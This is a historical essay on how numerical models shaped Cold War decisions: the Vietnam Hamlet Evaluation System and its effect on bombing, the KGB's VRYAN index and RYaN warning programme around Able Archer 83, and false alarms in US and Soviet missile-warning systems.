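The war could also improve the figures by displacing people. At a press conference in December 1967, a journalist noted that the population rated as secure had grown by 500,000 that year, and that about the same number had moved into refugee camps. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, did not deny that the system might be counting refugees as a gain in security. Allen said in 1985 that about 2,000 of the original 13,000 hamlets had disappeared, and he blamed American military operations,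 above all the bombing.

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) gave no warning of the Tet Offensive, the wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam in January 1968. That December, Congressman John Tunney called HES "garbage in, garbage out" and reported that it could not give an accurate picture.

### From letter grades to an algorithm

Two studies in 1968 found that advisers' grades did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to build a more objective version of the system. The new version began collecting data in July 1969. Instead of assigning grades, advisers answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, and a mainframe computer calculated the score. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the algorithm and explain how it works.

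Most of the questions belonged to one or more of 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the computer started by assuming that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then updated these probabilities after each answer with Bayes's rule:

P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) × P(class) / P(answer)

In a made-up example, the question is whether anyone saw armed guerrillas in the hamlet that month, and the answer "no" has a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.4 in a C, 0.2 in a D and 0.1 in an E. These add up to 2.3. If each grade starts with a probability of 20 per cent, one "no" raises the probability that the hamlet is an A to 0.9/2.3, or 39 per cent, and lowers the probability that it is an E to 4 per cent. The computer gave five points for an A, four for a B and so on down to one for an E, and averaged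 the points weighted by these probabilities. The average here is 3.9, which the computer rounded to 4, so the submodel's result was a B.

Finally, the computer combined the 19 rounded results, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down.

This method was more sophisticated than the old average, and the advisers could not easily manipulate it because the probabilities were secret. But the probabilities came from opinion. Memos that Dell and Querubin found show that, for one submodel, the designers surveyed military officers, who were told they had "been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers disagreed widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The calculation also treated each of the advisers' answers as independent evidence, so two questions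 about much the same thing would have overstated the certainty of the result.

Rounding also distorted the grades. For example, a hamlet with two submodel scores of 4.5 would get an A, because both round up to 5. A hamlet with scores of 4.9 and 4.4 would get a B despite its higher average, because those round to 5 and 4. Nobody at headquarters could notice this. VoxEU's summary of the research explains that the computer did not save or print the exact scores, so Air Force planners saw only the rounded ones.

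### What the rounding revealed about bombing

Planners used the grades to help choose where to bomb. Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence. Commanders planned most of them in advance under a quota, and considered a hamlet's security grade along with friendly troop positions, enemy movements and the region's goals.

The effect of bombing on an insurgency is normally very hard to measure. Air forces bomb places where the enemy is already strong, so bombed villages will have more guerrillas afterwards even if the bombing has no effect. Dell and Querubin realised that the rounding solved this problem. They found the secret probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and took the advisers' answers from computer tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. From these they could calculate the exact scores, which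 no planner had seen.

Two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades because the system rounded their scores. In a simplified example with two submodels, one hamlet scores 4.70 and 4.49, and another scores 4.70 and 4.50. That hundredth of a point might come from one adviser's answer to one minor question, but 4.49 rounds to 4 and 4.50 rounds to 5, so the first hamlet gets a B and the second an A. In the real data, a hamlet just inside the A grade had about a 5 per cent chance of a strike near its homes in a given month. For a hamlet just inside the B grade, rounding had roughly doubled that chance, to about 10 per cent.

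Dell and Querubin compared about 12,200 hamlets when each first came near one of the four thresholds between grades. Being just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28 per cent. Hamlets just above and just below the thresholds had been similar before the scores came out, and the score did not seem to affect where ground troops, naval forces or aid teams went. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. Later differences between the two groups therefore probably came from the strikes.

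To estimate the effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin essentially divided the difference in outcomes across the threshold by the difference in strikes. They then calculated how going from no strikes to the average number would change outcomes over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
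| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

Village guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so outside fighters moving in could not fully explain the increase in them. Dell and Querubin suggest that bombs often hit civilians instead of insurgents, and that anger at this brought the Viet Cong new support. Strikes also made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next security scores and made further strikes more likely.

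The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Being below a threshold changed bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 percentage points, so the effects in the table come from scaling up a small difference about sixfold. For guerrilla squads, the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 5 to 49 points. Taken literally, the second row means that the Viet Cong's political organisation would have been inactive almost everywhere without bombing, which is hard to believe.

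The results also apply only to some hamlets. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it regardless of its grade, so the study cannot show what those strikes achieved. Four-fifths of the hamlets were near the thresholds between A and B or between B and C, and few were in the most dangerous areas. At the threshold between C and D, the grade had no visible effect on bombing.

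Many of the outcomes also come from HES itself, and advisers might have graded bombed hamlets differently. Dell and Querubin checked this against military records and opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, which showed a similar pattern. They also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between an Army region and a Marine region. The Marines used less firepower and worked more closely with villagers, and hamlets on their side suffered fewer attacks. That comparison is weaker because the two services may have differed in other ways.

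The study is valuable for the history of decision models because it can show what leaders would have done with a different output, which is the hardest of the usual questions to answer. Planners treated an A and a B differently even when the difference was meaningless. They could not tell when this was true of a particular hamlet, because the designers had given them letter grades without decimals. But they could have known that a score for insecurity is no evidence that bombing will reduce it, and nobody had tested the score for that purpose. The quotas existed regardless of the scores, so the algorithm probably affected which hamlets the Americans bombed more than how many.

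### Did commanders believe the numbers?

Daddis, a historian of the war, describes a familiar story in which General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, ignored the population and fought a conventional war for high body counts. The story fits the popular term *McNamara fallacy*, which means relying on what one can measure and treating everything else as unimportant.

Askonas, drawing on Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, reports that Westmoreland's headquarters, MACV, collected more than 180 measures, and that Westmoreland knew the body count's limits. History News Network's *Judging What's Vital* adds that his broad plan included protecting towns, strengthening South Vietnam's army and rebuilding rural areas. Most officers understood that morale and political strength mattered and were hard to measure.

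This shows that Westmoreland didn't believe in a single number, but not that the command used its numbers well. HES alone produced about 90,000 pages a month, and MACV put less effort into analysing data than into collecting it. With so many measures and no agreed way to weigh them, anybody could find figures to support either optimism or despair. HistoryNet's review of Daddis's book also describes a confusion between fighting effectively and making progress. The Americans had data showing that they were winning militarily while Hanoi seemed to be winning politically.

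The fallacy also does not fit McNamara very well in his later years. Dell and Querubin note that he began urging President Johnson to find a way out of the war as early as 1966, when unfavourable evidence was building up. They contrast him with two national security advisers, McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow, who based their case for bombing on theories about deterrence and economic development and paid little attention to Vietnam's history. By their account, McNamara's respect for evidence eventually led him to a better conclusion than his colleagues reached from theory.

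Scholars have also found the hamlet data more informative than Tunney's verdict suggests. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used HES to study killings of civilians and found that they depended on how much territory each side controlled. Existing theories predicted this pattern, which worthless data would be unlikely to show. Dell and Querubin found that large changes in the later scores closely followed changes in security. Scores also tended to fall over the period they studied, which suggests that ambitious officers were not steadily inflating them.

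These findings are compatible with the wartime criticisms. If every adviser grades half a letter too generously, the national total is wrong, but a researcher can still see which hamlets are safer than others. Presidents and generals mostly wanted the national total, which was the weakest part of the system. It was reasonable to use HES to find districts in trouble, but much less so to use it as proof that the war was going well.

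*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012) argues that the whole approach was mistaken, both in Vietnam and later in Afghanistan. An insurgency and a sensible campaign against it both vary from place to place, but a central headquarters has to strip out local detail before it can add the reports together. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* adds the example of two hamlets with identical statistics, where roadside bombings increase in one because a beaten enemy is making a last effort and in the other because insurgents are moving in. More accurate counts would not help an analyst tell the two apart.

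Connable proposes "contextual assessment", which keeps evidence together with its local circumstances. This would probably have helped a district adviser, but someone in Saigon still had to divide troops and money among 44 provinces, and the long narrative reports of the early 1960s had gone largely unread. A sensible compromise would have been to send the scores up with the advisers' doubts attached. The original HES worksheet had spaces for a confidence estimate and written comments, but the single grade included neither.

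### The computer that said the war was over

The best-known story about computers in Vietnam is almost certainly a joke. In Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's 2017 documentary, the military historian James Willbanks tells how officials fed everything they could quantify into a Pentagon computer in 1967 and asked when they would win. The machine ran all weekend and printed a single card with the answer that they had won in 1965.

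Willbanks introduced the story as apocryphal. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* traces it to a book on American strategy by Harry Summers. In Summers's version, the incoming Nixon administration asks the question in 1969, and the computer takes only a moment to give 1964 as the year of victory. Summers called it a "bitter little story" that circulated near the end of the war. Neither version names a program or anyone who saw the card.

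A real project slightly resembled it. In October 1967 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic that would combine enemy infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. According to the newspaper, senior intelligence officials had met in secret and failed to devise one, and their superiors had told them to keep trying. Nextgov speculates that some trial version might have shown that victory had already passed its peak, but offers no evidence that one did.

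## The KGB's VRYAN model and the war scare of 1983

Researchers could rebuild the American scoring system in Vietnam decades later because its computer tapes and design memos survived. Much less is known about the program that the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, supposedly used to score an entire superpower. Several historians reject most of the popular account, which holds that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s believed the United States was about to attack, partly because of this program, and that they nearly struck first when NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in November 1983.

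Nearly all the detail about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The report stayed secret until October 2015. The Board's members and staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but they interviewed no Soviet officials.

### A score for Soviet power

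The program was called VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It measured what Soviet writers called the *correlation of forces*, the overall balance of military, economic and political power between two sides. Putting a number on that balance made some sense in Moscow. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, Fischer (1997) notes that Marxist theorists of the 1970s thought the correlation of forces had a scientific basis.

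According to PFIAB, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it online in 1979. KGB officials had told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that they could no longer assess the balance without one. The database held 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency sent secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo received monthly reports.

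The program's designers fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

At first some KGB officials hoped that technical progress would raise the score. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

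In about three pages on the model, the Board used "reportedly" at least five times and acknowledged that it did not have the individual data elements. Censors also blacked out the sources of several important claims. The most alarming of these is that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. This claim follows a deletion in the released text, so readers cannot tell whether it describes a Soviet plan or one informant's opinion. The executive summary omits most of the Board's caution and describes a program that would "objectively measure" the correlation of forces and warn when a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified.

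Fischer also mentions a KGB computer estimate, which he dates to early 1981, that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. He cites a 1995 *Washington Times* article, so this may not be an independent source.

PFIAB tried to fill the gap with American simulations "approximating the VRYAN model". In these simulations, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives after a surprise attack. But the Americans simulated a missile exchange, while VRYAN was an index that included currency reserves. The American result therefore helps explain why Soviet generals might have worried, but it is very limited evidence of what the KGB's program printed.

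### What the weights decide

An index of this kind can be written as

score = 100 × (w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …)

where each r is the ratio of Soviet to American strength on one factor, each w is the weight of that factor, and the weights add up to 1.

An invented version with only three factors shows how much the score depends on the weights. In it, the Soviet Union has as many missiles as the United States (a ratio of 1.0), half the economy (0.5) and three-tenths of the technology (0.3). If the designers give missiles a weight of 0.5, the economy 0.3 and technology 0.2, the score is 50 + 15 + 6 = 71, which is above the KGB's desirable margin. If they swap the weights for missiles and technology, the same facts give a score of 20 + 15 + 15 = 50, which is well below the safe level.

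The weights also determine how fast the score falls. If Soviet technology slips from 0.3 of the American level to 0.1, the first version drops from 71 to 67, still well above the critical threshold of 40. The second drops from 50 to exactly that threshold.

In both versions the Soviet Union still has as many missiles as the United States. A country's main protection against a first strike is its ability to hit back, and a country with a poor economy and backward computers can do that if enough of its missiles survive. A weighted average lets weakness in other factors cancel that strength, so an average over 40,000 factors was a poor way for the Politburo to judge whether an American attack would be suicidal.

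The choice of factors made this worse. PFIAB reports that they were the ones Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. Steel, labour and harvests would matter much less in a nuclear war that might end within hours than they had in a war that lasted years.

Fixing the American score at 100 also meant that the Soviet score could fall while the Soviet Union grew stronger. Suppose the Soviet score is 50, and over some years Soviet strength grows by 10 per cent and American strength by 30 per cent. The Soviet score falls to 42, even if the American growth came only from commerce, such as computer sales.

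### The premise inside the model

A low score indicated Soviet weakness. KGB analysts read it as a warning of attack only because they assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. The program could not test that assumption. However carefully the 200 employees updated the data, they could learn only how close the Soviet Union was to a threshold set in advance.

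The United States had a much greater nuclear advantage for years after 1945 than it had in 1983, and it did not attack, which was evidence against the assumption. That is only one case, and a Soviet analyst could have argued that Reagan was different from Truman and Eisenhower. But no case supported the assumption, so the thresholds of 40, 60 and 70 had no record of success.

Soviet military doctrine made it more dangerous to assume that weakness invites attack. Military writers held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in exercises Soviet forces regularly struck just before an expected NATO attack. Someone who accepted both the assumption and the doctrine could treat a bad economic statistic as a reason for war.

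It is less clear that the leaders believed the first half. Yuri Andropov ran the KGB until 1982 and led the Soviet Union from that November until his death in February 1984. In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that the new American government was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes an East German record of his private talk two months later with Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. Andropov told Mielke that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted superiority so that they could declare checkmate without fighting. On that view, a falling score meant years of American bullying, which a pre-emptive strike would not have remedied.

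### The watch for signs of attack

Many writers also use the name VRYAN, or RYaN, for a Soviet intelligence programme. In 1981 Andropov ordered the KGB to work with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, to look for signs that the West was preparing to attack. Intelligence services across the Soviet bloc joined in. The VRYAN model was an index of Soviet strength, while the *RYaN programme* was meant to detect a coming attack.

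KGB stations abroad received their first instructions in November 1981. A much more urgent set followed in February 1983, a few months before NATO was due to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The KGB calculated that a Pershing II could reach its targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes. The missile's actual range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. Because a launch would leave so little time to respond, the KGB wanted to detect the decision to attack, which it expected seven to ten days before the launch.

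Miles sorts the signs into four categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at the White House; officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls; more maintenance on long-range missiles |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering the Soviet bloc; embassies destroying documents in bulk |
| Civil defence | Blood drives; checks on fallout shelters; museums closing to move their collections |
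| Economic | Large assets moving to neutral countries such as Switzerland; mass slaughter of livestock |

Most of these signs make some sense separately. A government that expected a nuclear war might well collect blood and hide its paintings. But blood drives and full car parks are common, so nearly every sign a spy reported would be a false alarm. The system depended on how analysts combined the signs, and they had not settled how to do this. In February 1983 Mielke complained that the list was still too narrow. The final version, with 292 indicators, dates from 1986.

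*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) gives a good picture of the programme's actual condition. Markus Wolf ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, and in August 1984 his staff spent several days with a KGB general named Shapkin. Shapkin told them that the KGB had set up a new division for RYaN only that July. He planned four sections, for round-the-clock duty, monitoring of the indicators, review of the general situation, and coordination. The section names were provisional because KGB officials were still thinking the matter through. The KGB had earmarked 300 posts for RYaN, 50 of them for the new division.

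Shapkin understood the statistical problem well. He warned against being misled by the number of suspicious measures on the Western side. He also noted that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without many of the preparations on the list. His answer was to include only signs that an attacker could not avoid giving, and to put the main effort into obtaining secret documents about the decision to attack. Mielke agreed that agents remained the most important source.

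The computers were not ready either. Shapkin wanted technology that could transmit and evaluate reports in real time, and the KGB had changed its research and procurement plans to get it. Drawing on Soviet experience, he warned the East Germans that computer projects without an integrated basic system might never be used.

### How a demand for signs produced signs

PFIAB described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports of war preparations, and the extra reports made the leaders more anxious. Its evidence comes mostly from the KGB station in London, where one officer, Oleg Gordievsky, was secretly working for the British.

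From early 1983 the station had to report every two weeks, even when it had nothing new. None of the officers covering RYaN there believed an American attack was near, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers kept reporting anyway. In March 1984 the chief ordered a report on a cruise-missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. His staff had taken the story from a British newspaper, but it went to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

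The KGB's custom of leaving specific sources out of field reports made matters worse. Analysts in Moscow could not tell when a cable only repeated the previous day's newspaper, or when its author thought the exercise was silly.

Pressure on stations to send alarming reports can make those reports much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst in Moscow puts the chance of a coming attack at 1 per cent, and three stations then each send an alarming report. If officers reported only what truly alarmed them, a report might be five times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary month. Three independent reports would then multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raise the chance of an attack to 56 per cent. But suppose the stations are under so much pressure that they each send an alarming report in 95 per cent of ordinary months and 99 per cent of months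 before an attack. Each report then multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, and the three together raise the chance to 1.1 per cent. An analyst who does not know about the pressure would put the chance at 56 per cent when it should be 1.1.

The evidence for the first half of the cycle is good. Headquarters received the signs it demanded, much as American commanders received the body counts they demanded. There is less evidence for the second half, the claim that these reports frightened the leaders. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that RYaN information went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. This shows that the information reached the leaders, but not how they interpreted it. The best London examples also date from March 1984, so they cannot explain events of the previous November.

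The cycle also stopped, which a truly self-reinforcing cycle should not do by itself. By mid-1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow felt that instructions about RYaN were becoming a ritual. In January 1985, the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, who replied with an expletive. PFIAB suggested that the leaders had reconsidered partly because the attack had not come and the huge search had found nothing concrete. If so, they could still learn from the absence of evidence, even while the KGB was filling its files with newspaper stories.

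### Able Archer 83

By the autumn of 1983 US-Soviet relations were very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new communication procedures, and the players simulated every stage of alert from normal readiness upwards.

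The Soviet response was unusual. According to PFIAB, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Air units stopped nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Soviet crews flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archers. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the alert and advised against matching it. He later became convinced that war had been close, and a letter he wrote on retiring in 1989 led to the Board's investigation.

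The Board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer" but that the depth of their worry was hard to gauge. It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It sharply criticised two 1984 American intelligence estimates that had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. But it presented its own account as a plausible interpretation and expressly not as the final word.

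Others have made stronger claims. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and wrote that KGB headquarters feared the countdown to war might have begun. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, argued in a 2016 collection of documents that the Soviets feared the Able Archer exercise might be a real planned attack. Fischer took a middle position. He thought the general fear of those years was genuine but, according to Miles, warned that the Able Archer story depended heavily on Gordievsky alone.

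### The case against a near-war

Miles used archives in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the former Soviet Union, and reached much the same conclusion about Able Archer as earlier sceptics such as the historian Mark Kramer and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. He argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise hid an attack and never considered striking first. He points out that all but one of the documents in Jones's collection are Western. They can show that some Americans believed the Soviets were frightened, but not that the Soviets actually were.

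East-bloc records show little alarm about the exercise. Before it began, an East German military report described its script and explained that the rehearsed escalation did not reflect NATO's actual view of the world. The Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognise a real order.

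The Politburo's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner went down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business, and the next was mainly domestic too. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come before the Politburo. Miles adds that when a satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles that September, the duty officer and the General Staff quickly dismissed the alarm.

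The telegram that Gordievsky remembered has not turned up in any archive. Kramer thinks that KGB agents probably passed on unfounded rumours about Able Archer and that Gordievsky misread them. In interviews for Ben Macintyre's 2018 biography, Gordievsky himself described the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The title of the East German report names a different NATO exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, though Miles explains that East-bloc observers treated the two exercises together. A Czechoslovak report he also uses dates from 1984, when it was already clear that no attack had come. Andropov was gravely ill and away from the Kremlin that November, and PFIAB noted that only a few Politburo members took part in security discussions. The lack of any such discussion on the Politburo's agenda is therefore weaker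 evidence than it would be if the leadership had been working normally. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside, and that several officials who would have known of such talks later denied any fear of attack.

Those denials came years later, from men with reputations to protect. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the General Staff, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but according to PFIAB he had called it imminent in 1984. Both sides have used the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Fischer cites his remark that Andropov was the first leader since Stalin who seemed to believe the United States might launch a surprise attack, and Miles cites his statement that Soviet policymakers never expected a new Pearl Harbor.

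Sources disagree even on when the alert ended. Miles, following Barrass, gives 9 November, the day NATO's script moved on to using nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened commanders would not have relaxed just then. That argument fails if PFIAB's dates are right. PFIAB says the flying ban lasted until the 10th and the alert was evidently over by the 11th, when the exercise ended.

On balance, Miles has the better case about November 1983. The alert shows that Soviet air commanders took precautions, but no one has produced a record of a Soviet leader considering a nuclear strike because of the exercise. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees with him and warns about studying foreign governments through American files. He also asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and whether Able Archer could have ignited it. The exercise was familiar and NATO had done little to hide it,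 so a calm response is only limited evidence of how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a real surprise.

The scare did influence Reagan. He wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone should tell them none was coming. Torigian, drawing on a later book by Miles, reports that Reagan sought a steadier relationship with Moscow partly because of this belief.

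### Did the Politburo trust the score?

Miles's account of RYaN seems to contradict PFIAB's, in which the model had been producing monthly assessments of national survival for the Politburo since about 1979. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The work was based at a research institute, and officials called it a "problem" until early 1985. Wolf thought it a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, observed in 1985 that American computers kept mistaking geese and forest fires for Soviet missiles, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. As late as 1986, intelligence officials in the bloc thought the technology needed much more work before anyone could base policy on it.

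The KGB may have had two systems, an older index of national power and a newer project to process signs of attack, which Western writers later merged because they had the same name. Miles himself writes that PFIAB called Project RYaN a "major factor" in Soviet fears of Able Archer, but the page he cites is about the computer model and fears of a surprise attack in general. Or the Board's informants may have described a plan as if it were a working machine. They did not invent everything, since the Board's description of a new section of 50 officers for RYaN fits the 50 posts in Wolf's note well. But that detail concerns the search for signs of attack, and no East-bloc document that Miles or Wolf describes contains the score of 45.

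PFIAB was unsure how much the model mattered. It first wrote that reliance on the model was probably a major factor in how Soviet leaders saw the danger of attack. Two pages later it admitted that the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear, that the program apparently had no tie to any military plan, and that there was no evidence of contingency plans based on the model's results. It suggested that the model might have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That is a reasonable guess, but their training could also have made them wary, since engineers know how often machines fail.

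Fischer makes the strongest claim that the search for signs of attack affected Soviet war plans. The KGB's instructions of February 1983 placed RYaN at the core of Soviet military strategy, and he infers that the high command probably meant to destroy the Pershings first if RYaN gave warning. His inference rests on the wording of a cable meant to make spies work harder, and he cites no military plan.

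Soviet leaders also had many reasons for alarm that did not depend on a computer. From early 1981 American aircraft flew straight at Soviet borders and turned away at the last moment, and in the spring of 1983 a fleet of 40 ships exercised within 450 miles of the Kamchatka Peninsula. They remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. It was also clear without the model's 40,000 data elements that the Soviet Union was falling behind. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, told an American journalist in 1983 that his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, since even the Defence Ministry did not have computers in every office.

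The order of events also suggests that Soviet leaders would probably have raised readiness and sent their spies looking for war preparations even without the model's score. The Soviet navy was already cutting the launch times of its missile submarines in 1980, before the earliest unfavorable result for which either PFIAB or Fischer gives a date.

If any of them treated the score of 45 as a measure of how likely an American attack was, they relied on it far too much, because it had no record of predicting attacks. But nobody has traced a Soviet decision to the score, so over-reliance on the VRYAN model remains unproven. The evidence that KGB headquarters relied too much on the search for signs of an attack is stronger. Officials there rewarded reports that their own officers in London thought worthless, though some of the praise may only have been meant to keep a bored station working.

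Scholars have never had general access to the KGB's archives. A few of the monthly reports, with any Politburo members' notes in the margins, would settle more questions than further interviews with retired generals.

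## False alarms in missile-warning systems

Missile-warning systems look for the missiles themselves, whereas the KGB's RYaN programme looked for signs that an enemy had decided to attack. Missiles are clearer evidence but leave only minutes to act. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers falsely reported several nuclear attacks. The people on duty doubted the computers each time, although writers often cite these false alarms as warnings against trusting machines.

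### How a warning travels

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), American satellites looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. In October 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles after picking up the rising moon (Gulf News, *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*), which does not look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite.

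The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radar also sent their data straight to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

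Officers assessed doubtful signals in telephone conferences. A *missile display conference* linked the duty officers at the command posts. If a threat seemed possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

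In 1979 and the first half of 1980, there were 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater listed only four threat assessment conferences for the same period. One concerned real missiles, which a Soviet submarine crew had fired in training. Another took place on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined it by telephone at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski the same day that the conference began when a radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast of Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom said the experience made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's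 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Five false alarms

The American entries in this table are based mainly on two secret reports to President Carter from his Defense Secretary, Harold Brown. The first is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), and the second is *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

| Date | Screens | Forces | Length | What exposed the error |
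|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars saw nothing |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at SAC | No action | 6 seconds | The display cleared almost at once |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles at SAC, then 200, later 2,020; other numbers at the Pentagon | Bomber crews started engines; the Pacific airborne command post took off | 32 minutes | Sensors saw nothing; the numbers made no sense |
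| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC; other numbers elsewhere | Bomber crews started engines | 17 minutes | Sensors saw nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, on a Soviet screen | No known action | Some minutes | Too few missiles for a real attack; radars saw nothing |

The November 1979 alarm was the most convincing American one because the false data simulated a Soviet attack. Technicians were using the simulation to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate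 test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that nuclear bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter in a secret memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but his account deserves more weight because the memo was secret and he admitted other mistakes in it.

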